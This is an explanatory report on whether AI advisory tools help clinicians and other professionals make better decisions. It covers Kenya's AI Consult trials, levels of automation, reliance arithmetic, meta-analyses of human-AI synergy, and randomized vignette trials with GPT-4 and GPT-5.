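# Should AI advise while people make the final decision? Evidence from medicine and other high-stakes work

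## What does it mean for AI to advise while a person decides?

Advisory AI suggests a diagnosis, a treatment or a risk rating and leaves the decision to a person. Most research on it comes from medicine, though judges and child welfare workers also receive such advice. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a simple example from Nairobi. The clinician Vyonne Njeri thought a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box then appeared on Njeri's screen with a prompt to check the boy's heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect present from birth. A specialist confirmed the defect and started the boy on medication.

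The software was AI Consult, a tool of the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health. In its 2025 trials it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI model trained on text that can read a case description and answer in ordinary language. AI Consult made a small contribution here by connecting a number already in the notes with an examination that Njeri had not yet done. Njeri did the examination, interpreted the sound and made the referral. She finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, so although this case illustrates the arrangement well, it is a poor guide to how often the advice helps.

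Software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care is called clinical decision support. According to ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US government's health technology office, such software needs medical knowledge in a form computers can use, information about the individual patient, and a system that combines the two in time to be useful. The category includes things that involve no AI at all, such as documentation templates and standard sets of orders for a condition. (Regulators draw the boundary in their own ways, partly by whether the clinician can check the basis of a recommendation.)

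In the Kenyan case, the person "decides" in the sense that clinicians did not have to follow the system's advice and kept responsibility for every diagnosis, prescription and referral. This description comes from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a UK research center and a partner in one of the trials. A decision that goes against the system's advice is called an override.

### The forms that advice takes

An alert is a warning about something specific. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, AI Consult, that produces them. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the notes, the record system sends the text so far to a model, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a checkmark, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before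 going on. The clinician still has to judge whether the warning matters for this patient. They also have to keep looking for problems that trigger no warning, which is easy to neglect. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits where the tool's last response on the diagnosis was red, but also in 21 percent of those where it was green.

Other forms of advice require different decisions from the person. If the AI gives a risk score, such as a 12 percent chance that a patient will develop sepsis, the doctor must decide whether the risk is high enough to act on and what to do. If it marks an image, for example with a box around a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist judges the spot and searches the rest of the image unaided. If it gives a ranked list of diagnoses, the doctor must choose among them and consider that the right one may be missing.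 A prediction set is a special kind of list built to contain the right answer at a stated rate, for instance in 95 percent of cases.

When AI gives a single recommendation, the clinician seems only to have to accept or reject it, but a clinician who has formed no view of the case has little basis for rejecting it. Software can go further and draft a plan, including the assessment, tests and prescription, for the clinician to edit. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician, told Michigan Public that he expects tools like AI Consult to move this way, with draft notes ready for the clinician to correct. This could save time, but clinicians would have to check every line of text they didn't write and look for anything it leaves out.

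One way this can go wrong is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It leads to commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. If Njeri had sent the boy home because the screen stayed green, that would have been an omission error. Deskilling is a slower harm, in which professionals who rely on a tool lose their ability to do the work without it.

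### Levels of automation

Engineers dealt with this division of work in cockpits and control rooms well before hospitals did. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) builds its ten-point scale on one that Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help; the person does everything |
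| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
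| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone |

Advisory AI covers levels 2 to 5, where the aviation safety site SKYbrary also places decision support for air traffic controllers. The important difference is between levels 5 and 6, because at level 5 the system acts only if somebody approves, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead if a busy person doesn't respond. AI Consult is at about level 4. An older Penda system reached level 5. MIT Solve's *Clinical Decision Support at Penda Health* explains that clinicians had to accept or reject each suggestion before closing the visit, and that an accepted suggestion automatically became a laboratory or pharmacy order.

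A single number describes a system only crudely, so the 2000 model separates four stages (gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out), each of which designers can automate to a different degree. A sepsis score, for example, automates much of the analysis but none of the choice. The scale also doesn't measure how hard advice is to ignore, so the yellow bell and the red pop-up have the same level even though they feel quite different to the user. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

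Some proposals mix levels. One is deferral, in which a rule sends each case either to the AI, which handles it at the top of the scale, or to a professional.

### From statistical prediction to language models

Researchers were comparing professional judgment with calculation before AI existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules on forecasts such as who would do well in training or which parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the expert. Meehl asked which of the two to trust. People who use AI as an adviser also hope that experts will do better with its advice than they did without it.

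MYCIN, the best-known early program for medical advice, grew out of discussions at Stanford University in 1972. It stored specialists' knowledge of infections as if-then rules. It worked backward from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it, asked the doctor for those facts, and then recommended antibiotics and doses. The opening instructions in the 1978 *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* describe its purpose as "to advise you" on the choice of therapy. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with nine human prescribers on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing which came from the program. MYCIN received an acceptability rating of 65 percent, and none of the nine people scored higher.

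Even so, hospitals never used MYCIN routinely. A doctor had to sit at a terminal and type answers to a long series of questions. Edward Shortliffe, who had written the program as a doctoral project, later co-wrote an editorial titled "Good Advice Is Not Enough".

Electronic records removed the typing, because a rule inside the record can run by itself. For example, a warning can appear when a doctor orders a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes. Penda's older system used such rules. It suggested a pregnancy test when a clinician entered a delayed period, and displayed the health ministry's treatment guideline when a clinician entered malaria. Korom and colleagues report that within 12 months Penda's adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent, though Penda was running other quality programs at the same time. But rules cover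 only the situations somebody has written them for, and patients come to a primary care clinic with nearly every kind of problem.

Machine learning removed some of that labor. Developers fit a model to many thousands of past records instead of writing each rule, and the model estimates the probability of an outcome such as sepsis or death in hospital. These models usually depend on structured data like laboratory values and vital signs. LLMs can also use clinicians' written notes, and the newest tools can take in a patient's whole record. AI Consult receives only the notes of the current visit and instructions that contain a summary of clinical guidelines and worked examples of red, yellow and green responses.

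People have kept the final decision through all these changes of technique, usually for four reasons. The clinician knows things that aren't in the record, such as how ill the patient looks. A person who also reviews the case can catch the software's errors. Patients want different things from treatment, and someone has to find out what each patient wants. Finally, a person, unlike software, can be held responsible for a bad decision. People disagree about whether these reasons hold up where AI alone does better.

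### How to tell whether advice helps

Much of the evidence comes from vignette studies, experiments in which professionals decide written or simulated cases, so no real patient is affected. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 such cases right and the AI alone gets 80. Both are right in 60 cases, only the doctor in 10, only the AI in 20, and neither in 10. The doctor now sees the AI's answers. In the 20 cases where only the AI was right, the doctor switches to its answer in 12, so adoption of right advice is 60 percent. In the 10 cases where only the doctor was right, the doctor keeps the original answer in 7, so resistance to wrong advice is 70 percent. If nothing else changes, the doctor with AI gets 60 + 12 + 7, or 79, cases right. This is augmentation, because the doctor with AI beats the doctor alone. It falls just short of synergy, which would require beating the AI alone as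 well.

Two other figures describe the accuracy of a tool that looks for a disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. If a tool scores 90 percent on both and 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 45 patients with the disease and 95 without it, so about two in three alerts are false. False alerts like these lead to alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many that do not matter. A stricter alert threshold reduces false alerts, but the tool then misses more patients with the disease.

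Reports of benefit can mislead by mixing relative and absolute change. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who had AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, which is a relative reduction. The absolute error rate fell by about 5.5 percentage points, or one fewer error for every 18 visits.

Medical trials often report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the number of patients who have the event divided by the number who do not, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 Kenyan clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group. These raw counts give an odds ratio of about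 1.08, which is slightly worse with AI. The published ratio is 0.77 because the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer. The adjustment matters because the two groups drew on the clinics very unevenly. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result like this. Researchers calculate a 95 percent interval with a method that would capture the true value 95 percent of the time if a study were repeated many times. Here the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a large reduction in the odds of failure, no effect, or a small increase. Michigan Public reported a 23 percent decrease that was not statistically significant. That is accurate for the adjusted odds, but readers would be unlikely to guess from it that the raw count of failures was higher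 with AI.

The same trial also shows why the choice of outcome matters. An expert panel reviewed the notes of 2,000 consultations and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, with an interval from 1.28 to 2.36. (If 60 percent of diagnoses were appropriate without the tool, this would imply about 72 percent with it, which is 20 percent more, not 74 percent more.) This is a process outcome, which measures the quality of the decision or the record. Treatment failure is a patient outcome, which measures what happened to the patient. Process outcomes respond quickly to a change in practice, but a panel that reads notes may give higher ratings to fuller notes as well as to better care. Patient outcomes are what patients care about, but in primary care they are often too insensitive to show whether decisions improved, because most people with a cough or a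 fever recover whatever the clinician decides.

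## When can a person with AI advice do better than either alone?

In the earlier example of 100 written cases, the doctor with AI advice got 79 right, one fewer than the AI alone, because the doctor rightly rejected the AI's answer in 7 cases and wrongly rejected it in 8. The same count gives an exact condition for synergy between any person and an AI.

### The accuracy formula

Each case belongs to one of four groups: both the person and the AI are right, only the AI is right, only the person is right, or both are wrong. Suppose that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it, and that they never reach the right answer when they and the AI both started with a wrong one. The share of right decisions with AI advice is then:

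> assisted accuracy = both right + (only the AI right × adoption of right advice) + (only the person right × resistance to wrong advice)

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this formula that uses the overall accuracy of the person and of the AI and assumes their errors are statistically independent. That assumption is unnecessary if the sizes of the four groups are known.

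A person who followed the AI every time would be right whenever both were right or only the AI was. Subtracting this from the assisted accuracy leaves:

> gain over the AI alone = (only the person right × resistance to wrong advice) − (only the AI right × (1 − adoption of right advice))

The product before the minus sign represents advice the person rightly rejects, and the product after it represents advice the person wrongly rejects. The person's discretion therefore beats always following the AI only if rightly rejected advice outnumbers wrongly rejected advice, which is the break-even condition. Augmentation similarly requires rightly adopted advice to outnumber wrongly adopted advice, and synergy requires both conditions.

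For a person with AI advice to do better than the AI alone, more than half of the person's overrides must be right in the cases where only one of them is right. That is difficult when the AI is the better of the two, because the person is then wrong in most of these cases. In the 100-case example, only the AI was right in 20 cases and only the doctor in 10, so a doctor who overrode the AI at random in those 30 cases would be right in one override out of three.

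In practice, people often reject correct advice. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, colonoscopy images, possible deepfakes, online reviews, news headlines and the risk that an offender would be rearrested. On average, the AI rightly disagreed with the person in 21 percent of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13 percent. People adopted correct advice only 34 percent of the time, but they resisted wrong advice 80 percent of the time. In every 100 cases, then, they adopted correct advice in about 7 and wrong advice in about 3, so the AI helped them. But they also rejected correct advice in about 14 cases and wrong advice in about 10, so they would have done better, on average, to follow the AI every time.

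This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine they seldom are. A missed melanoma usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. If a doctor's overrides mostly prevent the worst errors, the doctor may be worth having even below break-even. Weighting each case by the harm of getting it wrong would account for this, but few studies do it.

### A worked example from dermatology

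Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded all the data needed for the formula. They asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, an LLM system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook before replying. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. This produced 736 decisions.

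| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

The physicians scored 70.8 percent alone and 82.6 percent with CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The next two figures are calculated from the published counts and do not appear in the paper. CORA alone was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5 percent, and a person who always sided with whichever of the two was right, the physician or CORA, would have been right in 692, or 94.0 percent. So there was augmentation, because CORA raised the physicians' score by nearly 12 percentage points, but no synergy, because physicians with CORA still scored lower than CORA alone.

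Physicians adopted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3 percent) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6 percent). The formula therefore gives 473 + 110 + 31, or 614 right decisions, but the physicians actually made 608. The formula is off by six because it assumes that physicians always keep a right answer when CORA agrees with it. Physicians gave up 23 right answers, 17 when CORA was wrong and six when it agreed with them. The counts don't show why they changed those six answers. A cited passage may have raised a doubt, or someone may have clicked on the wrong option.

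The physicians rightly rejected 31 pieces of advice and wrongly rejected 61, which left them well short of break-even. About one in three of these overrides was right. Random overrides would have been right in 22 percent of cases, so the physicians had some sense of when CORA was wrong, though much less than they needed. Even rejecting the wrong advice in all 48 cases would not have been enough to offset the 61 right answers they rejected. If they had resisted wrong advice only as often as they did, they would have had to adopt more than about 82 percent of the right advice to do better than break even.

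Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the full set, so 87.5 percent is weak evidence of its accuracy on questions its sources don't cover. Every physician also answered first alone and then with CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the questions rather than from CORA's advice.

Physicians who thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer were more likely to accept right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9 percent) if they saw support and in 17 of 50 (34 percent) if they saw none. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8 percent) if they saw support and in 23 of 25 (92 percent) if they saw none.

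A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. But they did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have rated the passages more generously. The numbers are also small, and the 95 percent interval around the 34.8 percent runs from 17 to 53.

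Physicians should not have overridden CORA just because they saw no support for its advice. In cases where exactly one of the two was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 when physicians saw support and in 50 of 75 when they saw none. CORA was therefore more likely to be right when its advice appeared supported, but even without apparent support it was right twice as often as the physicians. In the unsupported cases, physicians resisted CORA's wrong advice 92 percent of the time, which preserved 23 right answers, but they also rejected 33 right answers from CORA. To do better than CORA, they needed some other sign of its errors.

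### What makes synergy possible

A person can correct the AI when they know an important fact that it doesn't have. Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book. Suppose an equation gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. If you learn that the professor has just broken a leg, you should ignore the equation. Broken legs are so rare that the equation has no term for them, but this one is important enough to settle the matter. The person who knows about it also knows that the equation leaves it out, so they can tell that this is a case where the equation is wrong.

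Clinicians may notice many "broken legs", facts that a formula lacks and that could justify overriding it, such as a patient's pallor, a smell of alcohol or a relative's account of what happened last night. But Meehl and later researchers warned that people allowed to override a formula whenever they see an exception tend to see too many. For example, a clinician may miss a heart attack because the patient "doesn't look like" someone having one. The break-even condition applies to broken legs too, so the clinician's exceptions must be real more often than not.

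The physicians in the dermatology study read the same question as CORA, so they had no private information about the patient, and they had no way to gather any. In the 44 cases where both started wrong, the physician never ended with the right answer. But in the Nairobi case, the diagnosis came from an examination that the software prompted. The formula doesn't account for advice that leads a person to gather new information. This may be one of the more valuable things that advice can do, and experiments with fixed written cases can't detect it.

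Synergy is also possible without private information if the person and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose again that the doctor is right in 70 percent of cases and the AI in 80 percent. If the doctor is also wrong in every case the AI gets wrong, choosing perfectly between their answers gives 80 percent accuracy, no better than the AI alone. Choosing perfectly would give 94 percent if their errors were independent, and 100 percent if they never made a mistake on the same case. In the dermatology study, both were wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected from independent errors, presumably because some questions were hard for everyone.

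As AI improves, a person can add less to its accuracy. In the physician study, CORA used Llama-4 Scout because the researchers wanted a model that a hospital could run on its own computers. With GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, CORA scored 93.0 percent on a larger set of questions of the same type. If an AI is wrong in 7 percent of cases, a person who corrected every error would add only 7 percentage points, and a modest rate of overriding correct answers would cancel that gain.

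Even when a person and an AI could do much better together than either alone, they will gain little unless the person can tell whose answer to trust in each case. How often the person follows the AI is a poor measure of this ability. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The pair scores 100 percent if the person corrects exactly the wrong answers, but 33.3 percent if the person overrides only right ones.

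Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. They measure both against the best score that an ideally rational person could expect with the information available. This is a fairer standard than the 94.0 percent above, which would require hindsight. A rough version of their calculation uses the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right but not both. Physicians rejected CORA's answer in 92 of these, although it was wrong in only 48. Because they rejected so many answers, even choosing perfectly which 92 to reject would have made them right in only 175 decisions, four more than following CORA every time. They were actually right in 141.

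### What the pooled studies found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

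The combination of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so augmentation was common. But it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07), so synergy was not common. These results are now historical because the studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly used AI that did not generate text or images.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design on different tasks, each with an AI that was 73 percent accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, less than the AI scored alone. People classifying pictures of birds scored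 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI.

They suggest the split arises because people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the formula produces some of the split even without any difference in judgment. If errors were independent and people in both tasks had the average habits from the ten datasets (34 percent adoption and 80 percent resistance), they would score about 63 percent on the hotel reviews, ten points below the AI, and about 81 percent on the birds, the same as they score alone. People who mostly keep their own answers lose a lot of accuracy when the AI is much better than they are, but little when it isn't. People actually scored 90 percent on the birds, far above the predicted 81 percent, so better judgment or less overlap in errors probably mattered there too.

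Few of the experiments gave participants feedback that could help them learn when the AI fails. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. Where people received both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the estimated g was 0.3, although the interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31. None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could account for the pattern. The hypothesis that feedback helps is still reasonable, and it is worrying for medicine, where the right answer may arrive months later or never.

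The result has so far held with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find newer studies and extract their results, and checked samples of the agents' work. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, people with generative AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The analysis covers only peer-reviewed studies, which usually test models that are no longer the best by the time of publication.

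*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the closest counterpart for medicine, analyzed 52 clinical studies. It also found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the pair rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. We would expect this from the formula, since juniors make more mistakes for the AI to correct and there are fewer cases in which they are right and the AI is wrong.

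Liu and colleagues also found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output simultaneously than when they judged the case first and then saw the output. Judging first keeps the initial judgment independent of the AI, but it likely also makes clinicians slower to give up their answer, so they accept less of the AI's correct advice. Seeing both at once should make them more likely to follow the AI, which helps when the AI is right in most disagreements but could do harm with a weaker AI. The result comes from comparing clinical studies that may also differ in other ways, so it is not a strong reason to prefer simultaneous use everywhere.

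### What averages over different tasks can show

These averages are good evidence against the common assumption that an AI and a professional with the final say will together outperform either alone. They also show that a tool can improve a professional's work even when the professional fails to use much of the benefit it offers.

These averages are much weaker evidence about any particular use. In the 2024 analysis, about 98 percent of the variation in the results on synergy reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so an average over hotel reviews, house prices and X-rays does not estimate the effect for any one of them. The uncertainty can be wide even within medicine. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled two studies and found that clinicians with an LLM scored 4.88 percentage points higher on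 diagnosis and management than clinicians without one (confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12). But the 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41.

The experiments also leave out things that matter in practice. A paid online participant who reads the same review as the AI has no extra information to contribute. Most results concern performance on a task, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually assessed effectiveness over the short term and rarely by patient outcomes. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the standard is the higher of two measured scores, human alone or AI alone, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. We therefore can't tell from the averages alone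 whether people should keep the final decision in a given job.

A hospital can measure the four groups in its own work if it records the clinician's answer before the advice, the AI's answer, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis. But this requires the sequential procedure that Liu and colleagues found less helpful, and it takes many cases. Of the 736 decisions in the dermatology study, only 48 could be used to test whether physicians resist wrong advice.

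## Do clinicians make better decisions with AI advice in controlled tests?

Individual trials are a better guide to what AI advice does for a clinician than the pooled results are. Most controlled trials of LLMs in medicine are vignette studies, and many have similar designs. Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran one of the best-known trials in late 2023 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024).

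Researchers randomly assigned 50 US physicians, about half of them still in training, to one of two groups. One group could use GPT-4, through ChatGPT Plus, as well as their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. The other group could use anything except LLMs. Random assignment tends to spread skill and effort evenly across the groups, so a difference in scores should come from either GPT-4 or chance. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

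For each case, the physicians wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two expert physicians used a rubric to award points for each answer, without knowing which group it came from. The best final diagnosis earned two points, and a plausible but less specific one earned one. A score of 76 percent in this trial therefore means 76 percent of the available points, not 76 percent of cases answered correctly. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, three times, and mixed its answers in with the others before scoring.

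### Two trials with GPT-4

Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent and scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from three runs through six cases, and its interval extends from 2 to 30 points.

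Every surviving chat log showed that the physicians used the tool, so they had not simply ignored it. Goh and colleagues thought prompting might explain the result. They had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, whereas the physicians had no training, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM at most once before. Physicians may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

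A second trial, reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, had a more encouraging result. It gave 92 physicians five cases that were mostly about how to manage a patient's care rather than what the diagnosis was. Management questions often have no single right answer. A 2-centimeter spot on the lung may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only for repeated scans if the patient has little time to live. The physicians received the information in stages, as they would in practice.

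Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent on average and those without it 35.7 percent, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). The GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, roughly the same as the physicians who used it.

The two trials don't establish that LLMs help with management but not with diagnosis. The management trial included some questions about diagnosis, and on those the physicians with GPT-4 gained about 12 points, twice as much as on the management questions. The difference between the trials' results could also be due to chance. A rough calculation from their published intervals puts the difference between the two effects at 4.5 points, with an interval from about −3 to 12. The second trial was larger and could detect a smaller benefit.

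The trials differ more in how much of GPT-4's advantage the physicians used. In the first, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than unassisted physicians, and physicians who used it gained about 2 points. In the second, it scored only about 7 points higher, and physicians who used it gained nearly all of that. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), another review, suggests that the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians interacted with the model could explain the difference. All four varied between the trials, so comparing the results can't show which of them mattered.

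Physicians may have matched GPT-4 on management partly because GPT-4 was not very good at it. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and which much stronger models have since followed. Its median score on the management cases was 86 percent, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4 and 41 percent for physicians with GPT-4. On the diagnostic cases it scored 97 percent, not clearly different from GPT-4's 92. No physicians worked with o1-preview in this comparison, so we don't know how much of the 45-point gap on management its advice would have closed.

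### Do physicians change their answers?

These two trials compared final scores, so we can't tell from them whether anyone changed their mind. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) recorded answers before and after the advice. In this trial, 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor who described feeling tired and short of breath after a walk. Half, chosen at random, saw a white man, and the other half saw a Black woman perform the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4.

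The right answer to the first question was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Without AI advice, only 12 percent of physicians chose it. Most preferred a stress test within two or three days, and about a quarter would have sent the patient home for a week. The physicians were willing to change their answers after seeing the advice, and accuracy over all four questions rose from 47 to 65 percent for the white man and from 63 to 80 percent for the Black woman.

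The advice didn't change the gap between the two patients, which stayed at about 15 points. Physicians did better with the Black woman, which is odd because an earlier study with the same videos had found bias. Goh and colleagues suspect that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. They had checked that GPT-4's suggestions stayed the same whatever race or gender the prompt mentioned, so the study could test whether physicians respond differently to the same advice, but not what happens when the advice itself is biased. With 25 physicians in each group, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

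There are other reasons to be careful with the 18-point gain. As in the dermatology study, some of it may have come from a second look at the questions. GPT-4 could not read images at the time, so the researchers described a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing to it in words. Some physicians had to spot the abnormality for themselves and missed it. Goh and colleagues think this mattered little, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality. When they repeated the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, the wrong answer that most physicians had started with.

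### A voice assistant in simulated consultations

In a written case, somebody has already asked the patient the right questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested AI advice in spoken consultations, where physicians had to ask more of the questions themselves. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid held 260 consultations with simulated patients voiced by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, further questions and suggested examinations. After each consultation, the physician could submit up to three diagnoses.

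At least one of these diagnoses was right in an adjusted 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it, a gain of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points, and the interval included zero. Consultations took about 11 percent longer with the assistant. The physicians without it had no reference materials, unlike those in the GPT-4 trials, so the comparison probably overstates the assistant's benefit. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

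The study can check for over-reliance better than most because the assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, where nobody saw its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent), compared with 19 of 47 (40 percent) for physicians who could not. Physicians and models get some of the same cases wrong independently, so agreement with a wrong suggestion doesn't prove that anyone followed it. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37. This suggests automation bias but isn't firm evidence of it, and trials that deliberately include wrong advice can test for it better.

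When the suggestion was right, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82 percent) if they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64 percent) if they could not, according to the published counts. Seeing a suggestion therefore raised agreement with it by about 17 or 18 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians benefited overall because the suggestion was right more often than not.

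The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy fell by 8 points. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this only as a hypothesis because they ranked difficulty by how well unassisted physicians had done. A case those physicians got right by luck would count as easy, and any other group would tend to do worse on it.

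### A trial with GPT-5

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants were mostly French kidney specialists. Those without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 percent of cases, compared with 57.5 percent for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1 percent, so participants who saw its suggestions closed about half of the gap between unaided participants and the model.

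Participants adopted right advice in 85 of 178 cases (48 percent). Only 1 of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 agreed, so 1 in 69 would not be the rate at which participants gave in to wrong advice. The advice did little harm here, partly because GPT-5 was seldom wrong when the physician was right.

In the AI group, accuracy rose from 25.4 percent before the advice to 57.5 percent after it, a gain of 32 points. But the group without AI scored 37.2 percent, so the AI group's advantage was only 20 points. The AI group may have started lower by chance, or because people put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise. Before-and-after comparisons, like those in the chest pain and dermatology studies, can therefore exaggerate the benefit of the advice.

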